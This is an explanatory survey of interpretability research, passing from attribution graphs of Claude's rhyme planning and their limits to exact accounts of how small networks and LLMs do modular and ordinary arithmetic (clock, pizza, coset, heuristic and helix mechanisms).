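Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected Claude to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that the model did not plan.

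In the attribution graph, features for the rhyme sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline between the couplet's two lines. The "rabbit" features then contributed to both the last word of the second line and the earlier word "like". The narrative read from the graph is that the model picks candidate endings before it starts the second line and writes towards one of them.

| Intervention | Predicted change | Observed change |
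|---|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the newline | the line ends in the other candidate, "habit" | it does, and the words leading up to it change to fit |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and inject "green" at the newline | "green" becomes a likely last word | it does |
| Do the same at other positions | little or no effect | no effect |
| Inject "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems | the line ends in the injected word | it does in 70% of cases |

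The changes to earlier words are especially useful evidence, because a feature that only stored a rhyme for later use would not need to affect "like".

The test on 25 poems goes beyond the original prompt. It shows that placing a word feature at the newline can steer the line, but not whether Claude puts one there itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

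### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes and call them "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in some context. They believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanism even in these cases.

Error nodes are one reason, because they feed into the graph but the researchers cannot interpret them or trace what produced them. The 30-million-feature transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

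The graphs also omit how the model computes where to attend, because the method copies the attention weights from the original run. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with induction. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which the induction circuit uses to locate that name. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 without showing how the model identified the right year.

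Labels are another source of error. The researchers mislabelled several arithmetic features when they relied on example texts, and found the mistakes by checking the features on every two-digit sum. They expect mislabelling to be worse for vaguer subjects such as refusals.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fair guide to which features affect which. The full effect of a disturbance was harder to predict. One layer after the disturbance, the local replacement model and the original had changed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the differences grew over further layers. The test in the case studies was more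 lenient, because the researchers usually changed whole supernodes, looked mainly at the direction of the effect, and chose the layer range where it was largest.

### From one prompt to the next

Strictly speaking, the Dallas narrative predicts what will happen if someone intervenes on the Dallas prompt, but a reader will probably take it to mean that Claude generally finds the state and then its capital. This broader account predicts "Sacramento" for Oakland, but so does an account in which Claude memorised every answer. Only the first account also predicts that "California" features inside the model will be active and will promote "Sacramento". The graph for the Oakland prompt did show this, but it is only one more prompt, with the same wording and another large city. A reader can't tell from the narrative whether the two steps will still work for a small town, whether the shortcut will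 take over, or what mistake the model will make.

The rhyme narrative is even harder to apply. Judging by the researchers' count, a prediction that the next poem will show planned-word features would be right about half the time. A failed prediction would not clearly count against the narrative, because the transcoder could have failed to capture the feature.

A researcher also can't rely on finding the same features again. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Lindsey and colleagues found more overlap when they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the language-independent supernodes, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A supernode label such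 as "say during" may refer to different features on different prompts, and a person has to decide whether the groups are equivalent.

The transcoder has weights that are the same for every prompt, and a map of these would give a more general account. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret such a map for two-digit addition but mostly could not elsewhere, partly because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

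Building a new graph for each prompt takes a few hours of human effort, by Anthropic's estimate, even when the prompt is only tens of words long. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes using additional prompts to group features and label the groups automatically. A fixed procedure would save time and let two researchers obtain the same supernodes from the same graph, which grouping by hand does not guarantee. People still do this step in some later work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to an open model that handles images and text, and human experts derived the final circuits.

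### Rhyme planning in open models

Outsiders couldn't repeat the Claude experiments because both the model and its transcoder are private. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Training a cross-layer transcoder still takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

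Several groups have since looked for rhyme planning in open models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between positions where a researcher can decode the coming rhyme from the model's internal activity and causally active planning sites. At a causally active site, replacing that activity with activity from a run aimed at another rhyme also redirects the output. Only a causally active site would support the Claude narrative.

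The newline doesn't play this role in every model. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the newline changes the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Consistent with this, a Gemma feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it. The corresponding Llama feature is active on the rhyming words but not on the newline.

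The timing of planning can differ too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traced couplets in Qwen-3 models, using only cases where the model had produced a rhyme. The larger models had an interpretable rhyming circuit, but they began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line. Rhyming features then stayed active until the model produced a rhyme. This is closer to the improvisation that Anthropic's researchers had expected from Claude. Ameisen also co-led *Circuit Tracing*, so a general bias against the method is unlikely to explain the result.

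*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tests the claim that steering matters only at the newline, using open models and open transcoders. It does not claim to reproduce the original method faithfully, and it notes that the original gives no steering strength for this experiment. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across the combinations tested. In one combination, swapping a single injected feature raised the measured effect from 3.5 times to 33,860 times. Effects also differed by six orders of magnitude between transcoders, which the study attributes to the transcoders rather than the models. The size of a steering effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact features, strength and transcoder used, but claims about where a plan is located can still be compared across models.

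## Small networks analysed completely: formulas and pseudocode

Researchers can try every possible input on small networks trained on arithmetic, which nobody can do for Claude. Trying them all makes it easy to check whether an account of a network holds for new inputs. Researchers have written unusually exact accounts of these small networks.

The usual task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clock time has modulus 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, a task with only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained it on 30% of these and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs but failed on the others until about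 10,000 rounds of training, when it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by adding angles. Let P be the modulus, let k be a whole number (the frequency), and let w = 2πk/P. The account has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
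2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these values:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights compare the result with each candidate answer c:
   - cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because adding P to a + b only turns the angle through k full circles.

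For example, take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1. Step 1 gives −0.22 and −0.97 for the 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for the 4. Step 2 then gives:

- cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22
- sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are also the cosine and sine of 2w, so 9 and 2 are the same point on the circle. Steps 3 and 4, with equal weights for the three frequencies, give these scores:

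| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Every frequency peaks at c = 2, but each one also gives fairly high scores to two wrong answers. These differ between frequencies, so they cancel in the sum. With modulus 113 a single frequency would be very fragile, because the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network in the study used five frequencies, and its account fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

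```
for c from 0 to 112:
    score[c] = sum over k in {14, 35, 41, 42, 52} of
               weight[k] × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)
return the c with the highest score
```

### Testing the formula

With the five weights filled in, this program runs on any input. But a one-line program that returns the remainder of a + b gives the same answers, so evidence that the network uses cosines has to come from its 1.4 million logits and the steps that produce them.

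Nanda and colleagues began with the weights from the MLP neurons to the logits. If the account is right, these should consist of one cosine and one sine wave for each of the five frequencies. Those ten waves reproduced the weights with an error of under 0.55%.

They then checked whether the activity that these weights read from the neurons follows cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), as predicted. For one direction at frequency 14, the largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity in step 2 requires these two coefficients to be equal and opposite, and they nearly are. Across all ten directions, the predicted waves explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

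The full formula, with five fitted weights, explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The unexplained 5% therefore seems to be noise that slightly worsens the network's predictions.

The ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

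The fit is looser for individual neurons. A formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. The multiplication in step 2 depends on these neurons and the attention heads, and later researchers have disputed how the multiplication works.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight. Both learned to answer perfectly, and both placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary network used the algorithm above, which they named the clock, and the constant-attention network used a different one, the pizza.

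The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of half the angle sum or directly opposite. To get the full sum, the network must double this angle. It can do so without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a network can easily compute absolute values. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version:

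```
x = cos(wa) + cos(wb)
y = sin(wa) + sin(wb)
A = (|x| − |y|) / 2
B = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / (2√2)
score[c] = A × cos(wc) + B × sin(wc)
```

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, this gives the answer 2 a score of 0.81, ahead of 0.53 for the answer 1. The trained network used a more complicated version, but the logits have roughly the same form:

- clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

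The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance from the centre to the midpoint of a and b. If a and b are close together on the circle, the midpoint is near the edge and the correct answer gets a high logit. If they are nearly opposite, the midpoint is near the centre and the logit is low. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, so the pizza algorithm can't tell the two sums apart with that circle alone.

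Four pairs of numbers show the difference for modulus 7. All have the sum 2, and both formulas choose 2 for all of them, but the logits for that answer differ (k = 1):

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6, 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues used several measurements to separate the algorithms:

- **Dependence on a − b.** They compared how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference and how much it varies overall. A ratio near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit. The ratio was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.
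- **Symmetry.** They measured how a logit responds to small changes in each input's embedding. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so both inputs should have the same effect. The average similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. Constant attention goes a long way towards guaranteeing this symmetry, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.
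- **Fit to the logits.** They kept one circle of the constant-attention network's embeddings and removed the rest. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula 75%.

The last result shows that testing only one formula can mislead. The clock formula gives every answer correctly and explains three quarters of the variance, but it is wrong for this network. The unexplained variance also has a clear pattern. With one circle left, the constant-attention network was right on only 33% of inputs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts.

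Neither formula covers every network that learns the task. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study had embeddings that formed clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

### One algorithm after all?

Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They downloaded a network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency, and examined each group's inputs over all pairs of numbers. The clock account predicts that these inputs form a circle, because the angles have already been added, while the pizza account predicts a filled disc of midpoints. The inputs formed a filled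 disc in both networks.

The explanation lies in the form of a single neuron's input, which is roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). The angles φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. When they are equal, the input becomes

2 cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

which contains the pizza's dependence on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock's version of the multiplication step is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. They did find a different shape, a torus, in networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side. There φ and ψ vary independently, and the neurons' inputs keep a and b separate.

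This finding changes the original account of the middle steps more than that of the first and last. The networks still begin by representing the numbers as points on circles, and Nanda and colleagues' formula still fits the logits of their network. The two kinds of network still differ in how strongly their logits depend on a − b. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much of the computation has to match for two algorithms to count as the same.

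In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) offer a more general account that covers both. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both.

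A set such as 3, 10, 17, … is a coset. A prime modulus like 113 has no smaller factors to provide exact cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the earlier table for 5 + 4, the numbers with positive scores at k = 1 (1, 2 and 3) form one approximate coset, and those at k = 2 (2, 5 and 6) form another. Only 2 is in both. The researchers call this method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem and report that it describes networks with one to four layers, with and without attention.

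The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For modulus 113, the theorem implies that six random frequencies are enough for the correct answer to beat every other by more than 0.6 with at least 90% probability. A modulus ten times larger would need eight. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies closely followed this logarithmic growth with the modulus.

The abstract algorithm covers more networks than the pizza formula, but it doesn't specify how a network computes its approximate cosets. So unlike the pizza formula, it can't predict that 6 + 3 will get a lower logit than 5 + 4.

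*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned addition from pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the trigonometric account to design networks with less freedom to memorise, with the aim of skipping the long delay before they generalise.

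### Permutations: matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another group consists of the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters. Two teams studied networks with the same design, trained to combine permutations, and reached different conclusions.

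Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations. Such an assignment is a representation. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the account runs as follows:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply by the matrix for the reverse of c and add up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c = ab.

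For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total in step 3 is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case of this one. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. They also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons' activity. Removing the directions that carried ρ(ab) for the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

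Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no sign of matrix multiplication except for a representation whose matrices are single numbers (1 for some permutations and −1 for the others). In their account, the neurons track cosets, which here are sets such as "all permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1".

One example neuron helps check whether two permutations, applied in turn, move an object from place 5 to place 1. Suppose permutation b, which acts first, moves the object in place 5 to place i, and permutation a then moves the object in place j to place 1. The combination moves the object from place 5 to place 1 only if i = j. The neuron receives 2i − 6 from b and 6 − 2j from a, which sum to 2(i − j). This sum is zero only when the places match, but the neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs a second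 neuron with the signs reversed. Their outputs add up to 2|i − j|. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, a network can identify any permutation of five objects.

The evidence for matrices also fits this account. The usual matrix for a permutation has a 1 in each position that corresponds to a move from one place to another, and zeros elsewhere. The coset neurons track these same moves, so a researcher can recover the matrix from neurons that never multiply matrices. The logits are also consistent with this account. If ab and c send three of the five objects to the same places, counting shared cosets gives a score of 3 and the more important representation gives 2. The two scores always differ by 1, so they rank every answer identically.

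Stander and colleagues therefore looked for predictions on which the accounts differ. For every neuron, they searched all the subgroups (the smaller groups inside the full one) for cosets on which the neuron's input was nearly constant. Over 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, most of them by a factor of more than a million. The matrix account doesn't predict this. They also changed the networks directly:

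| Change | Accuracy | Reason in the coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | the paired neurons swap jobs |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | matching places no longer cancel |
| Make every neuron output the absolute value of its input | 100% | each neuron can do the work of a pair |

The last change lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Replacing a basic operation after training rarely improves a network, and the coset account explains why it did here.

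Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure missing from both the representation account and the coset account. The networks learn a small set of vectors, which the matrices from the representation account shuffle among themselves. For permutations of five objects, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of vectors from the set, which connects the matrices to the cosets. When Wu and colleagues turned the accounts into proofs of a network's accuracy, only the combined account gave a useful guarantee.

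### What checking every input can settle

Trying every input measures a network's accuracy exactly and finds even rare failures. It also shows how a neuron behaves across all inputs, whereas a label based on a few examples can be wrong, as Anthropic's researchers found with some of Claude's arithmetic features. The pattern in a − b that distinguished the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm is clear in a full table of logits but would be easy to miss in a small sample.

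Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues could both check all 14,400 pairs of permutations, but they still disagreed about the mechanism. Stander and colleagues strengthened the case for their coset account by finding a change to the network for which it made a distinctive prediction. Checking every pair also covers only one trained network at a time, and Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with the same design and data learned different representations when they started from different random weights.

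Checking every input soon becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. Permutations of six objects form 518,400 pairs, and permutations of ten objects form about 13 trillion. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token prompts. At that scale researchers have to test a sample, or use the account to show that the network must treat large groups of inputs alike.

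## Ablation studies of networks that add up many partial rules

Two-number arithmetic is one of the few tasks on which researchers can test a large language model with every possible input. Numbers from 0 to 300 give only 90,601 additions. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied such problems in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. They concluded that each model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general algorithm or a memory of every sum. The heuristics are partial rules that each slightly raise the scores of some answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

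Most of the published detail concerns Llama3-8B. It was right on 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B got fewer than half of the problems right overall.

### From 226 − 68 to 3,200 neurons

The running example is "226 - 68 =". Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce 158 in a single step.

To find the circuit, they patched one attention head or MLP at a time with its activity on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component counted as important if the patch made 158 less likely or 38 more likely. The circuit works in three stages:

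1. The first MLP adds numerical information to each number. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8.
2. Head 16.21 copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, head 2.2 copies the operator, and head 15.13 copies the second number. Subtraction needs three more heads, and multiplication needs 17 more.
3. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer at the equals sign. A simple classifier could read the answer from the model's activity there, but not at earlier layers or other positions.

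Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.96, though the four values in their appendix average 0.95. They calculated it from the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, which they call NL:

faithfulness = (NL of circuit − NL with everything ablated) / (NL of full model − NL with everything ablated)

This measure is lenient. If the circuit gives 158 a logit of 19 and 168 a logit of 20, NL is still 0.95, even though the circuit's answer is wrong.

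The researchers then patched individual neurons in the later MLPs. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers. The sets for different operations overlap only partly, so the researchers treated them as four circuits.

### From neurons to rules

An active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and this vector raises the logits of certain tokens. Neuron 12439 of layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68 it therefore raises the logit of 158, along with those of 157, 168 and every other number in the range.

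By looking at many neurons, Nikankin and colleagues arrived at five families of rules:

| Family | Example of when the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | the result lies between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | the first number is even |
| Digit pattern | a number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

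Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't directly favour any sensible answer. The researchers think these neurons' output is used by later neurons.

No single rule picks out 158, but a few together can. Suppose three rules about the result apply and each adds one point to every number that fits it:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
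|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the real model the points are unequal, and hundreds of neurons contribute.

A program assigned the rules to neurons. For each neuron and each rule, it did the following:

1. Record the neuron's activity on every prompt for the operation.
2. If the rule concerns the result, multiply each activity by the amount that the neuron's output favours the correct answer.
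3. Count the prompts that satisfy the rule, and call this number k.
4. Take the k prompts with the highest values from the earlier steps.
5. Assign the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of these prompts satisfy it.

For example, 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions with non-negative results have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron matches the rule for that range if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 prompts are among them, so up to 1,686 can have results outside it.

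By this procedure, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. A match is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the result would overlap with the range rule by about 9%, far below the 60% threshold. But half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap with that rule by about 50%. Each neuron also has many rules it could match, including 83 remainder rules for each of the two numbers and the result. The paper does not report how many unimportant neurons match some rule, a comparison that would make the 91% more informative.

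### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules with two kinds of ablation. In one, they chose a rule and set all the neurons that matched it to zero. They then compared 100 prompts that satisfied the rule with 100 that did not. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the prompts that satisfied the rule. The average drop was 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%. (The starting figure is odd, because the researchers say they chose prompts that the model had answered correctly.)

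They give two reasons why the drop was not larger. Many neurons don't respond to some of the prompts their rule covers, and other rules still support the right answer when one is missing.

The other ablation chose neurons separately for each problem. The researchers used the two numbers and the correct result to work out which rules applied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. In all four models, this did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply, so the problem and the list of rules were enough to find neurons that mattered for that problem.

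That is a prediction, but the comparison is a weak test of it. The procedure labels each neuron according to the prompts on which it is most active. Neurons with other labels are therefore likely to be less active on the prompt, so removing them should have less effect even if the labels are poor descriptions. A harder test would compare the chosen neurons with others that are just as active on the same prompt.

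The researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000, when it first did well at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons that already had their final rules accounted for an average of 79% of what the rule-matching neurons contributed. Removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout training. They saw no sign that one mechanism replaced another, which is what happens when a small network first memorises modular addition and later learns a general method.

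### What the rules predict about wrong answers

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B, if it answers by combining many partial rules, might make mistakes because too few rules cover some problems. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong, and found that the ones it got wrong had more matching neurons on average.

They then added up how much all the rule-matching neurons raised the correct answer's logit. This total was only slightly higher for the problems the model got right, but they conclude that the model fails when its neurons raise that logit too little. The calculation used each neuron's measured activity, which a reader with only the list of rules would not have. It also left out how much the neurons raised the logits of wrong answers. The model gives 168 instead of 158 if 168 has the higher logit, even when the neurons raise the logit of 158 a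 lot.

More seriously, the idealised list never predicts a wrong answer, because every rule about the result refers to the *true* result. If each neuron followed its rule exactly and raised all its numbers equally, every applicable rule would support 158, and no other number could get more points. Llama3-8B's errors on 16% of multiplications must therefore come from whatever the rules leave out, such as a neuron that should respond to even numbers but stays inactive on 226.

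So the list predicts which neurons will matter for a problem and on which problems the model's performance will drop most when a rule is removed, but not which problems the intact model will get wrong or what wrong answers it will give.

### Adding numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as Nikankin's team had, and also Llama3.1-8B. They argue that all three models add numbers below 100 with the clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had proposed for small networks trained on modular addition.

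In their account, the model represents a number a with nine values:

- a itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so the whole arrangement is called a generalised helix. The circle with period T = 10 gives the last digit, and the one with T = 2 separates odd from even.

To test the helix fit, they replaced GPT-J's real vector for a number with the fitted one and measured how much it raised the correct sum's logit. At the best layer, the real vector raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms by only 3.09.

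In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then move the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. Researchers dispute the same step in the small networks.

This account is more useful for explaining errors. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The researchers found that the logits usually rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also get high logits. They had first suspected a failure to carry, but when GPT-J's answer was 10 too low, the last digits were no more likely to require a carry than they were for its other errors.

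A small calculation shows why. With equal weights for the four circles, an answer that differs from the correct one by d scores:

cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100)

The right answer scores 4. An answer that is off by 1 scores only 1.12, but one that is off by 10 scores 3.81, because only the largest circle gives it a lower score than the right answer. The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the errors, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. But it gives a reason to expect that mistakes will usually be off by 10, which the list of rules does not.

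### Rules or waves

Many of the rules are easy to restate as waves. "Ends in 8" describes a neuron whose activity peaks once every ten numbers (a period of 10), and "even" describes one whose activity peaks every two. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves with their four periods to the inputs of 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values and ablated all other neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

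Other rules don't translate as well into periods. A neuron with a period of 100 that responds to results from 150 to 180 should also respond to results from 50 to 80, but the range rule predicts that it won't. In Llama3-8B, one subtraction neuron matched the rule "the result is a multiple of 8", which corresponds to none of the four periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the neurons in Llama3-8B look different from those they found in GPT-J. Their helix for a + b also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well. They acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

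The two accounts mostly describe different parts of the computation. A neuron can't be active only for results between 150 and 180 unless it receives some information about the difference between the two numbers. The rules leave out where that information comes from, and the helix account is an attempt to explain it. In GPT-J, the later neurons respond mainly to a + b, and someone who examined any one of them alone could still see it as a separate rule.

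The two studies do conflict over whether the rules are independent. If many neurons read one shared representation of a + b, damage to that representation should affect them all at once. The evidence for such a representation is good in GPT-J but weaker in Llama, and most of the evidence for separate rules comes from Llama. Neither study is enough to show that language models in general use "no algorithm", or that they use the clock.

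### Digits, and two paths in Claude

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that the neurons are also organized into groups that handle the units, tens and hundreds separately. They tested these groups by moving activity from one problem to another. For example, when they ran 347 + 231 (which is 578) with the units group's activity from 261 + 512 (which is 773), the model answered 573.

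Changing the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B produced the intended answer in 68.5% of additions, compared with 51% for the units group and 33% for the tens group. All three rates were lower in the 70B model. The main experiments used only problems without carrying or borrowing, so they exclude problems such as 226 − 68. In a separate test, the researchers used the units group's activity from a problem that required a carry. The model's probability rose mostly for the answer with the new last digit and an unchanged tens digit, which suggests that the model handles carrying outside the units group.

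Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some of the heuristic neurons are fragments of these groups. One neuron in the hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999. This is a range rule, but it also means that the hundreds digit is 9. Another neuron, in the units group, responds to even results. They looked at only the top 20 neurons per group and layer, and describe this analysis as exploratory. The groups contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer, far more than the circuits of Nikankin and colleagues, so the two analyses are not just different ways of sorting the same neurons.

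Using attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has two parallel paths for addition. One estimates the answer and the other finds its last digit. The second path includes features that work like entries in a lookup table. One such feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. For 36 + 59, combining an estimate of 88 to 97 with a last digit of 5 would leave only 95.

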